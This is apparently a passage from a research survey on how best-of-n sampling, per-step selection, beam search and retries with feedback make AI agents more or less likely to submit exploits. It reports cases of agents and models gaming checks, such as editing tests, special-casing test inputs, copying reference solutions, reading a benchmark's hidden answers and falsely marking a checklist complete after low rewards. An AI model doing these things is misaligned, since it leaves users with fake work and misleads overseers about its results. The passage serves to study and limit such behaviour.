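Best-of-n sampling can't make an exploit more than n times as likely, however bad the scorer is. To prove this, let $A$ be any set of outputs, such as all exploits, and let $p$ be the probability that a single candidate $Y_i$ is in $A$. The winner is one of the n candidates, so it can be in $A$ only if at least one of them is. The probability of that is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities:

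$$P(\text{winner in } A) \le P(Y_1 \in A) + \dots + P(Y_n \in A) = np.$$

So if one sample in 10,000 is an exploit, best-of-16 submits one at most 0.16% of the time. The bound holds for any scorer, even if the candidates aren't independent. If they are independent, the exact maximum is $1-(1-p)^n$, which gives the 63% in the first example. But every candidate must have the same probability $p$, and this isn't true when later candidates build on earlier ones, as in population search or retries with feedback. The bound also covers only one choice, and an agent that selects at every step makes many.

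Researchers more often measure selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which summarizes how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If $Q(y)$ is the probability that the model writes output $y$, and $P(y)$ the probability that the scaffold submits it, the divergence is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence of the submitted outputs from the model's original distribution is the average, over submitted outputs, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each output's probability. With the natural logarithm, it is measured in nats. Best-of-n sampling makes no output more than n times as likely, so the divergence is at most $\ln n$.

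A slightly lower limit comes from looking at ranks. Let $u$ be the fraction of the model's outputs that score below a given candidate. For a single candidate $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of n it has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1} \ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Ties and repeated outputs can only reduce the divergence. It is at most 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000, so it grows very slowly with the number of candidates.

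The same limit applies to the benefits of selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) that if quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, no selection method with a divergence of $K$ can raise average quality by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For best-of-16, the bound is 1.92 standard deviations, and a perfect scorer achieves 1.77.

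For exploits, the n-fold bound is more useful than the divergence bound. Best-of-100 has a divergence of up to 3.6 nats. Another method with the same divergence could raise an exploit's probability from 1% to 87%, but best-of-100 can raise it to at most 63%.

### How quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this effect in 2022. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then sampled answers from a version of GPT-3, selected the ones a smaller reward model scored highest, and scored those with the large one.

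As n grew, the small model's score for the winner kept rising, while true quality rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

fitted the true quality of the winner relative to an unselected answer. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, where it still predicted well.

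The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Doubling the distance quadruples the divergence, and because divergence grows with the logarithm of n, reaching zero takes far more candidates than reaching the peak. If quality peaked at n = 16, it would return to the unselected level at about n = 4,200 under this formula, so going moderately past the peak lowers quality only slightly.

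Larger reward models had a higher $\alpha$ and a lower $\beta$, so quality peaked higher and at a greater divergence. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. When a larger model wrote the answers, selection improved them less because they were better to begin with, but quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the scorer was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a scorer may keep preferring longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps. They did not think their models could manipulate the scorer deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Current agents can read a test file and write code to suit it, so the formula is a poor guide to when exploits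 will appear in their work.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment in September 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard of quality. They trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 candidates. The best quality a scorer could reach at any n grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the formula had no added constant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the best achievable gain by only 40%. For the smallest scorer, a plain logarithm fit the results about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth.

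Their theory also implies that the divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so in best-of-n sampling, n should grow roughly in proportion to that number. If n is smaller, the scaffold doesn't use some of what the scorer has learned, and if n is larger, it mostly selects for errors.

### Is best-of-n a poor way to choose?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that best-of-n is a poor way to use an imperfect scorer, even with the best choice of n. They let $\varepsilon$ be the typical size of the scorer's error on the model's ordinary outputs (the root of the mean squared error). They then compare the winner's expected quality with that of some better source of answers. The shortfall has two parts:

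- A part that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, because more candidates make it likelier that the batch contains a good one.
- A part that grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, because more candidates make it likelier that the scorer badly overrates one.

The second part follows from the n-fold bound. Selection can put up to n times the usual weight on outputs that the scorer gets wrong. Because $\varepsilon$ is an average of squared errors, this factor of n becomes $\sqrt{n}$.

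The best compromise between the two parts leaves a shortfall of about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and Huang and colleagues construct cases where no n does better. A cleverer method can reduce the shortfall to about $\varepsilon$. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the shortfalls are roughly 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-n does worse because increasing n makes it more likely to find a good candidate but also leaves it more exposed to errors.

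Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute this in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Block is also an author of the earlier paper. The newer paper replaces expected quality with the win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model, and measures the scorer by the share of pairs it ranks in the wrong order. By those standards, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that works by sampling and scoring, up to a logarithmic factor. Sriraman and Block conclude that the earlier result came from its assumptions, not from a basic flaw in best-of-n.

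Both results can be true, because the bad cases in the earlier paper contain rare outputs whose true quality is very different from their score. These outputs greatly affect average quality but have almost no effect on the win rate, since a disastrous answer and a slightly worse one each count as a single loss. The win rate is a reasonable measure for chat answers, where people mostly say which of two they prefer, but it suits exploits less well. An agent that deletes a failing test and one that deletes a customer's data would each lose one comparison, even though the second does far more harm.

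According to both papers, too large an n is harmful. In Sriraman and Block's bound, the harm from scoring errors grows in proportion to n. If the scorer puts 1% of pairs in the wrong order, the bound guarantees almost nothing beyond a few dozen candidates. Both papers also find that a well-chosen n is close to optimal when every answer is simply right or wrong, because expected quality and win rate are then equivalent. Many coding tasks roughly fit this description, so the choice of n matters more for them than the choice of method.

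Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call a rise followed by a fall reward hacking, and the point where quality starts to fall the hacking threshold.

The theorem is too strong as stated, because it allows true quality to depend on the score in any way. The scorer that overrates one candidate in a hundred is a counterexample, since quality there rises, falls and rises again. The theorem requires quality to be bounded, but capping it at extreme values doesn't change this shape. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if quality itself changes direction at most once going up the scorer's ranking, for instance if answers improve up to the 95th percentile and get worse after it.

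### Choosing n

The simplest remedy is to stop at the right n. Khalaf and colleagues offer a procedure called HedgeTune for finding it:

1. Collect a sample of candidates with both the scorer's rating and a trusted measure of true quality, such as the verdict of a more expensive judge.
2. Replace each rating by its rank $u$ between 0 and 1, and let $r(u)$ be the true quality at that rank.
3. Find the n at which a small increase would no longer change the winner's expected quality, by solving

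$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

In the example of the overrating scorer, this equation has one solution near n = 25, where quality stops rising, and another near n = 250, where it stops falling. Neither is the best or worst n overall, because quality is lowest with a single candidate and is higher well beyond n = 1,000 than at n = 25. Calculating the whole curve is safer than relying on these solutions and takes the same data.

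Most of the effort would go into the trusted measure, because somebody would have to inspect a sample of the agent's high-scoring candidates for exploits. The sample would also have to be large. Estimating what happens at n = 1,000 requires knowing the quality of the top 0.1% of outputs, and a sample of a few hundred may contain none of them. A new model or a different kind of task would need a new sample.

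### Soft selection

Another remedy is to favour high scores without always taking the highest. In soft best-of-n sampling, the scaffold draws n candidates and picks candidate $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s_i}$, where $s_i$ is its score. At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate is equally likely to be picked, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Soft selection gives little protection if it uses raw scores and an exploit scores far above the other candidates. At $\lambda = 1$, a candidate ten points above another is 22,000 times as likely to be selected. Khalaf and colleagues use ranks instead, so the best candidate is at most $e^\lambda$ times as likely to be selected as the worst.

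One test of soft selection used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a scorer that was right except at the top, where a higher score meant lower quality. When the reversed part was the top 5%, soft selection with the best $\lambda$ gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-n from around n = 50 upward. Another test used small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, as Gao and colleagues had done. Where quality rose and then fell, soft selection with a well-chosen $\lambda$ reached the peak and avoided the decline. Where the scorer conflicted with true quality throughout, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the scorer.

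### Pessimism

A pessimistic method lowers a candidate's score, or limits its chance of winning, where the scorer is likely to be wrong. Huang and colleagues' algorithm sets a cutoff score and picks among the candidates above it with probability proportional to their margin over the cutoff, so a candidate with twice the margin is only twice as likely to win. A separate setting controls how cautious the choice is, and n can then grow as far as the budget allows without quality falling below a guaranteed level.

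They compared the pessimistic method with best-of-n at n = 8,192 on school mathematics problems, using Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. With the weakest of four scorers, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with no selection, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest scorers, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%, and best-of-n was very slightly ahead. Every answer in these tests was either right or wrong, and the theory predicts that best-of-n will do well under that condition.

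*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adjusts the reward model's scores. The method trains a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A poorly predicted answer is probably unlike anything in the training data, so the method lowers its score in proportion to the squared prediction error. Yu and colleagues call this caution because it reverses curiosity, in which some learning systems use the same kind of error as a bonus to encourage exploration.

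They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on two sets of mathematics problems and one of mixed reasoning problems. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
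| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, which supplied the typical answers for training the second network. On the other two sets, the penalty did better alone than combined with the reward model, so ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer would have worked best. Part of the gain may come from formatting. In the example Yu and colleagues discuss, the reward model gave the higher score to a long, wrong answer that did not follow the required format, while the penalty ranked a short, correct answer that did follow it higher.

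The second network has to predict the features well, but not too accurately. More accurate versions were worse at detecting unusual answers because they also predicted the features of those answers well.

Caution would probably catch an exploit that looks strange, such as a program that exits before the tests run. It would be less likely to catch the leap-year special case, which looks like ordinary code. It would also lower the score of an unusual but correct solution, which on a hard task may be the only correct one in the batch.

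### Quantilizers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of outputs, as ranked by the scorer. It needs no estimate of where the scorer goes wrong. At $q = 0.1$, a scaffold could draw 1,000 candidates, keep the top 100 and submit one of them at random.

Quantilizers come with a guarantee about harm. Discarding the other outputs makes each remaining one at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. So for any cost $c(y)$ that is never negative, including costs that nobody has thought of,

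$$\sum_y P(y)\,c(y) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_y Q(y)\,c(y).$$

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of an unselected sample. The same bound holds for best-of-n with $n$ in place of $1/q$, so it loosens with every extra candidate, while the quantilizer's bound stays fixed once the designer chooses $q$.

Suppose again that 1% of samples are exploits and that exploits always score highest. Best-of-1,000 almost always submits one. The quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ submits one 10% of the time, because on average ten of the top hundred candidates are exploits. Best-of-10 has nearly the same risk, 9.6%, with a hundredth of the samples, but its honest work is somewhat worse. If the scorer ranked normally distributed quality perfectly, the quantilizer's submissions would average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean sample, against 1.54 for best-of-10.

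Sriraman and Block derive the same selection rule differently, as the solution to a problem that rewards high scores and penalizes outputs whose probability has risen too much. They prove that it matches the best achievable win rate, again with a well-chosen setting, and that its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. Their analysis is purely theoretical, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where people can tune n.

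The guarantee limits genuine solutions as much as exploits. If the model solves a hard problem once in a thousand samples, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ submits that solution at most 1% of the time. Best-of-1,000 with a perfect scorer would submit it 63% of the time. A smaller $q$ raises the 1% limit, but it raises the limit on exploits by the same factor.

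## Does choosing at every step make exploits build up over a run?

Choosing at every step makes exploits build up if the scorer consistently prefers them. The most direct test, on agents doing command-line work, found no increase but was too small to rule one out.

Choosing at every step can make exploits build up in two ways. An agent that follows a single path has another chance to take an exploit at every turn. When several partial attempts compete, as in beam search, a small advantage can compound because the same branches score higher every round.

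### A single path

Suppose an agent takes 40 turns, and at each turn one sampled action in a thousand would be an exploit. Without selection, the run includes an exploit with probability $1-0.999^{40}$, or 4%. With eight candidates per turn, the agent draws 320 actions instead of 40. If the selector picks an exploit whenever it sees one, the probability rises to $1-0.999^{320}$, or 27%. Other selectors would give quite different results:

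| How the selector treats an exploit among eight candidates | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Always picks it | 27% |
| Is twice as likely to pick it as any other candidate | 7% |
| Has no preference | 4% |
| Picks it only if all eight are exploits | almost 0 |

Even in the first row, enrichment is only about 7. When a single action is enough for an exploit, enrichment can't exceed 8, because the risk without selection also grows with every turn.

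An exploit that needs several actions in sequence can exceed that limit. Suppose it takes three actions, each with a 1% chance at its turn. Without selection, an agent completes the sequence once in a million runs. With a selector that sees eight candidates at each step and always picks the needed action when it appears, the agent would complete the sequence about 460 times as often, which is still less than one run in 2,000.

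Many exploits also begin with a harmless step. In the leap-year example, opening the test file is a normal thing to do, but it makes the special case more likely later. To count such steps, let $V_t$ be the probability that the run ends in an exploit if selection stopped before turn $t$ and the agent carried on alone. At the first turn, this is simply the risk without selection. After the last turn $T$, it is 1 or 0, depending on whether the run did end in an exploit. The changes in between add up to the whole effect of selection:

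$$P(\text{exploit with selection}) - P(\text{exploit without}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_{t+1}-V_t)\right].$$

Exploits therefore build up only if the selected actions raise this probability on average. Bhandari and colleagues prove a similar result for success. Selection at every turn helps if the chosen actions raise the expected reward on average over the situations the agent actually reaches, even if some of the choices are bad.

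### Command-line agents

Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether their selectors encouraged exploits. They used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ran each task four times per setting. Two models proposed actions, Qwen3.6-35B and the larger K2-Horizon-375B. Two others, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, acted as selectors. The table combines the results for the two selectors:

| Agent | Candidates per turn | Pass rate | Passing runs | Exploits among them |
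|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 261 | 2 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 555 | 4 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 546 | 3 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 169 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 376 | 5 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 393 | 1 |

Pass rates were higher with selection, but the share of passing runs that were exploits was not. Overall, it was 0.7% with selection (13 of 1,870) and 0.9% without it (4 of 430).

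A DeepSeek model counted the runs that contained exploits, working as an agent in a separate sandbox with access to the hidden tests, the reference solution and the full record of each run. It flagged runs that edited the tests, copied the reference solution or fetched a published answer, but not runs that installed packages or read documentation. In two of the flagged runs, the agent being tested took apart a compiled program to recover the exact scene it was supposed to recreate. In three others, two of which had no selector, it copied a one-line fix from the public source code of the OCaml programming language.

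In one case, the selector's own choices led to the exploit. The task, mteb-retrieve, was ambiguous, and at turn 21 the selector picked an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public repository. Its stated reason was that the task's source code probably defined the expected answer. Over the following turns, it kept picking actions that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. Repeated selection could make this kind of multi-step exploit much more common, but it happened only once in the 1,870 passes.

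The result is strong evidence against the worst case, in which the selectors choose every available exploit. At the baseline rate, that would have produced roughly 35 exploits with four candidates and 70 with eight, but the actual numbers were 9 and 4.

A smaller increase remains possible, since an approximate 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.3, which includes a doubling. The true uncertainty is larger because repeated runs of the same task are not independent. Detecting a doubling reliably would take about 2,500 passing runs in each group. The judge came from the same model family as one of the selectors. It reviewed only passing runs, so it would have missed any exploit that failed the hidden tests.

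The conditions favoured honest work in three ways:

- Both selectors were stronger than the agents they supervised. Each solves more than 80% of these tasks when working alone.
- The prompt asked for correct, genuine progress and told the selector to mark down premature submissions.
- The selector saw the task and the record of the run, but not the hidden tests, so it could not favour an action because it would satisfy them.

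Selectors often made the agent follow the task's exact wording. One task asked the agent to divide a large dataset into folders of at most 30 items each. Three of the four baseline runs put 330 pieces into one folder, checked a different limit and submitted. With selection, two of eight candidates wrote a program to divide the dataset, and Kimi-K3 rejected the one that would have put 31 items in the main folder.

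Selection also shortened the average run from 65–70 turns to 34–41. If each turn had a 0.1% chance of an exploit and the selector neither favored nor avoided exploits, going from 70 turns to 34 would cut the chance of at least one exploit in a run from about 7% to 3%. The shorter runs could therefore partly hide any tendency of the selector to favor exploits.

Weaker forms of bad practice did not build up either. On 36 of the harder tasks, a judging model looked for tests that pass even when the code is wrong. It found them in 58% of Qwen's unselected runs, and selection lowered this rate by 14 to 17 percentage points. For K2-Horizon, the rate was 18% without selection, and selection did not change it significantly.

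Bhandari and colleagues did not test a selector weaker than the agent. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) came closer by having a 9-billion-parameter model choose among its own proposed actions. When the model saw all the candidates in one list, it passed 49% of runs with four candidates and 51% with eight, compared with 50% without selection. When GPT-5.6 Sol made the choice instead, the same agent passed 68%. The small model's own choices therefore barely changed its pass rate, but pass rates don't show whether the share of exploits changed.

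The small model did better when it compared candidates in pairs, and improved further after training on Sol's judgments. Even after this training, its choice of the best action matched Sol's in 68% of cases during the first four turns but only 54% between turns 17 and 32. If Sol's choices were usually right, the small model's became less reliable as the run went on.

### Robots

In robot experiments, researchers can control the scorer's mistakes. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They ran it in simulation on 60 cases, such as handing a can of soda to a person, with ten episodes for each case and setting. The model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time. A verifier predicted the result of each in a physics simulator and scored it, weighting safety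 and progress equally. The robot carried out the highest-scoring movement and then chose again, up to 40 times per episode.

Khattar and colleagues then put one of three errors into the verifier's simulator, leaving the robot's actual surroundings unchanged. The simulator placed objects about 10 centimetres from their true positions, or it made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands.

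| Selection | Completed the task safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, verifier with errors | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Selection with a faulty verifier was slightly better on average than no selection, though the three-point difference could be partly chance, but most of the possible safety benefit disappeared.

At the same time, the verifier missed more unsafe actions as the number of candidates grew. Khattar and colleagues tested this on saved decisions from 40 of the cases, with errors in the objects' positions. They discarded every candidate that the verifier predicted to be unsafe and chose the one with the most predicted progress from the rest. This rule chose an unsafe action 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75. The rise may be somewhat overstated, because in 268 decisions the verifier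 rejected all of the first five candidates, and those decisions count only in the larger sets.

The verifier can miss more dangers even as the robot breaks fewer rules overall. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include one without any danger the verifier can predict, but it also includes more candidates whose danger the verifier misses and so can't filter out. These misses are false passes, and nothing suggests that the robot's model targeted the verifier's mistakes.

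The count of 161 comes from comparing choices made in the same situations, so it doesn't show accumulation over an episode. Other data show it, because the number of episodes with at least two missed unsafe choices rose with the number of candidates under all three errors. But some of the later mistakes came after the robot had already broken a rule, so those didn't add to the number of spoiled episodes.

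The worst individual results look much more alarming. Safe handovers of the soda can fell from 50% (five episodes) with five candidates to 10% (one episode) with 75. Khattar and colleagues say they picked these examples after seeing the results, to illustrate the effect. But one of the larger examples held up when they added episodes. In a group of tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 77% with 30 candidates to 64% with 75.

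Soft selection recovered some of the loss. With 75 candidates, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the verifier underestimated the arm's strength, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it overestimated it. Both results are higher than the perfect verifier's 49.8%, which is possible because that verifier is perfect only for the next five control steps. With misplaced objects, the gain was only about one point. The best setting was different for each error, and Khattar and colleagues found it by comparing several.

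*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) found larger losses with scorers trained on human or simulated preferences. At each step, the planner made 256 variations of a 20-step plan, averaged them with more weight on those that scored higher, carried out the first action of the result, and planned again. One task was to open a drawer with a robot arm. The original policy, which supplied the starting plan, opened it in all ten runs. With a scorer trained on 300 human comparisons and nearly all the weight on the best-scoring plans, the arm failed in all 20 runs, pulling at the air about 10 centimetres in front of the handle.

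Bakshi and Bose split each episode's result into contributions from individual steps, much like the sum above. On the drawer task, where the original policy scored 898 points in total, the contributions from selection added up to −373 points with the human-trained scorer and +632 with a perfect one. On a second task, sliding a plate, the contributions from selection stayed positive, and the loss came from effects beyond the 20-step plan. The chosen plans were better in the short term but left the arm in a worse position. On a third task, opening a window, search helped with every scorer they tried.

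### Competing branches

With several partial attempts in competition, a trait can spread from a few branches to most of them. Suppose a fraction $x$ of the branches has some trait, such as code that excludes only the year 1900, and the scorer keeps these branches $r$ times as often as the others. If new steps preserve the trait, one round of selection changes its share to $x'$, where

$$\frac{x'}{1-x'} = r\,\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

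Each round multiplies the odds by $r$, so after $t$ rounds they have grown by a factor of $r^t$. Starting from 1% of branches, the expected shares are:

| Advantage per round | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 | 0.35% | 0.12% | 0.015% |
| r = 1.1 | 2.6% | 6.4% | 31% |
| r = 1.5 | 37% | 97% | almost 100% |

The trait has to persist for this to happen. If a fraction $m$ of the branches loses it each round, a rare trait spreads only when $r(1-m)$ is greater than 1. With $r = 1.5$, the trait levels off at 40% of branches if 20% lose it each round, and dies out if more than a third do. Knowledge of the test years stays in the context, so it is likely to persist longer than a particular line of code, which the agent may rewrite.

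The advantage also has to last for exploits to keep building up. Once a branch passes all three leap-year tests, its score can't rise any further, and honest branches can catch up. When they do, $r$ is 1. Chance also matters in a small beam. With four branches, a trait can't be present in only 1% of them, so it is either absent or already in at least a quarter.

### Search against step-by-step reward models

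The early evidence on branching search comes mostly from mathematics, where researchers trained reward models to rate each step of a solution. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared beam search with best-of-n on high-school competition problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. Beam search was clearly better with a small budget, but with up to 256 solutions its advantage shrank and it often did worse than best-of-n.

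On the easier problems, a bigger budget lowered beam search's accuracy. Some solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting the reward model. On moderately hard problems, beam search beat best-of-n, and on the hardest neither made much progress. They argue that the reward model already judges most solutions to easy problems correctly, so further search mainly amplifies irrelevant features that the reward model has learned to score highly. On harder problems, search can still find correct steps that the language model rarely produces.

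Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a similar reversal with two 7-billion-parameter models. Beam search did better than independent sampling when it produced one solution, but worse when it produced 32. In one comparison, a lead of more than 20 percentage points became a deficit of about 5. The main cause was that the scorer discarded every branch that could still have led to the right answer. Bad selection accounted for 77% to 89% of the failed searches they analyzed with one type of scorer. These were misjudgments, and they don't show that exploits replaced the discarded branches.

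Yu and colleagues found the largest losses on hard problems, the opposite of what Snell and colleagues found. But Snell and colleagues let the reward model choose the final answer in both methods, while Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was right. That standard rewards variety and assumes a perfect final check, so discarding branches lowers the score more, especially when only a few branches are good.

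In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) varied the scorer while keeping the search the same. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions in ten subjects, with beams of up to four branches. A reward model trained to judge steps raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. Scoring by the model's own confidence in its text, which takes less compute, left accuracy unchanged for one model and lowered it by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two. Those drops are no more than about one and a half times their standard errors, so they are less certain than the gains.

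Dalal and colleagues explain the drops by the winner's curse, using a model with one right candidate among many wrong ones. They estimate that search stops helping beyond

$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

candidates, where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality between right and wrong candidates and $\sigma$ is the size of the scorer's random error. But this model can't explain a result below that of a random choice. All candidates have the same random error and the right one has a higher average score, so it is still more likely to win than any particular wrong one. For selection to do worse than chance, the scorer must actually favour some wrong steps, perhaps because they are fluent.

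There is less 2026 evidence on exploits in tree search by agents. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) still lists reliable reward models as a fundamental challenge and warns that extra search can lower accuracy. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) reports an experiment that looked specifically for gaming. An agent designed machine-learning pipelines and gave reasons for its choices, and a verifier tested those reasons. The agent could game this check by making fewer claims. It did so when instructed, but search did not discover the trick, even when the verifier strongly influenced the score, so selection had no exploit to amplify.

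### Why the results differ

The most important difference is whether the scorer can rank the candidates it is given. Bakshi and Bose's scorer ordered 88% of unfamiliar pairs correctly in an ordinary test, but its scores for the planner's own candidates for opening the drawer had a correlation of only 0.07 with true quality. Those candidates were small variations on one plan, and many led to situations missing from the training data. When Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 comparisons on the planner's own behaviour, the result rose from 504 points to 834.

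The human-trained scorer failed for a related reason. The person was right almost 98% of the time when they could decide between two clips, but they called 55 of the 300 pairs a tie. With the true order filled in for all 300 pairs, the planner opened the drawer in six runs out of ten. The planner needed the fine distinctions between similar candidates, which the ties left out. An agent choosing among eight proposed commands has the same difficulty when the commands differ by a single option.

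A consistent error also accumulates much faster than a random one. Over 40 choices, an error that always favours the same kind of action adds up to 40 times its size. Independent random errors partly cancel, so their total typically grows with the square root of the number of choices, to about six times the size of a single error. This fits the robot results for misplaced objects, where the verifier's errors were random and large. Safe completion was 44.5%, almost the same as with no selection, so the noise made selection nearly useless but not clearly harmful on average.

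The command-line selectors had another advantage over the learned scorers because they reread the task at every turn and could check each action against it. This helps against exploits that break a stated requirement, but it helps less when the task is unclear, as with mteb-retrieve, or when the scaffold chooses by a test result. A selector given only the three leap-year tests would have no basis for rejecting the special case at any step.

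## What changes when an agent sees why its last attempt failed?

Feedback can make an exploit more likely on the second attempt than on the first. Independent retries draw every attempt from the same distribution, so each attempt is equally likely to be an exploit, and retrying only adds more chances for one to occur. An error message gives the model information about the check, which it can use to target the check on its next attempt. In experiments, the effect was large when the agent started with little information about the check, and much smaller when it could read the tests from the start. Seeing another agent's exploit can have a larger effect than seeing failures.

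### Directed variation

Suppose the maintainers of the leap-year function add a hidden test that requires False for 2100. The special case that excludes only 1900 fails it, and the scaffold reports that `is_leap(2100)` returned True where the test expected False. The next version might implement the full rule, or it might exclude 2100 as well. If the hidden tests covered ten century years, an agent could pass them all by excluding one more year per retry.

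This is directed variation: new candidates lean towards what the check will accept before the check has filtered them. To see its effect, let $h_k$ be the probability that attempt $k$ passes honestly and $e_k$ the probability that it is an exploit, given that the model has seen $k-1$ failures. The chance of accepting an exploit within $N$ attempts is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} e_k \prod_{j=1}^{k-1} (1-h_j-e_j).$$

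The product is the probability that all earlier attempts failed. With independent retries, $h_k$ and $e_k$ never change, and the exploit share of accepted answers stays at $e/(e+h)$. With feedback, the share depends on which of the two grows faster. The table gives the results of five attempts, starting from an honest rate of 30% and an exploit rate of 1%:

| What each failure changes | Honest answer accepted | Exploit accepted | Exploit share |
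|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (independent retries) | 81.6% | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| Honest rate rises by 10 points | 95.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Exploit rate doubles | 79.8% | 9.8% | 10.9% |
| Both | 92.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

Feedback makes exploits rarer when it helps the model learn more about the task than about the check. In the last row, the model learns about both, and the scaffold submits more honest work and more exploits than it would with independent retries. If the task is infeasible, doubling the exploit rate after each failure raises the chance of submitting an exploit from 4.9% to 28%.

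Selecting among five candidates from an unchanged model can't raise a 1% exploit rate above 5%. With feedback, the rate can exceed 5% because the later attempts come from a different distribution.

### Separating feedback from extra attempts

A scaffold's logs may show exploits becoming more common with each attempt even if feedback has no effect, because the tasks that still fail after many attempts may be the ones most prone to exploits. Researchers can isolate the effect of feedback by giving the agent the same tasks and the same number of attempts under two conditions, one where each attempt starts afresh and one where the agent sees its earlier failures. Any difference between one attempt and several fresh ones comes from having more chances, and any further difference when the agent sees its failures comes from the feedback.

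*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) credits the idea of in-context reward hacking to *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024). The term describes a model pursuing a high score in an unintended way while working on a task, rather than learning to do so in training.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) come closest to the full comparison in *Honesty to Subterfuge*. They asked models to go through a checklist for launching an experiment and record whether every item was complete. Some items were not, but the scorer gave a high reward only for making the list look complete. In one condition, each attempt started afresh. In the other, the scaffold showed the model its low reward, prompted it to reflect on how to do better, and let it try again with everything still in context.

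GPT-4o-mini never exploited the scorer in 10,240 independent attempts, but did so in 2% of runs with reflection. With no exploits in that many attempts, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 0.03%, so even ten independent attempts per run would produce an exploit in at most 0.3% of runs. Other models went from just above 0% to as much as 97%. The feedback was only a score, with no explanation of the failure.

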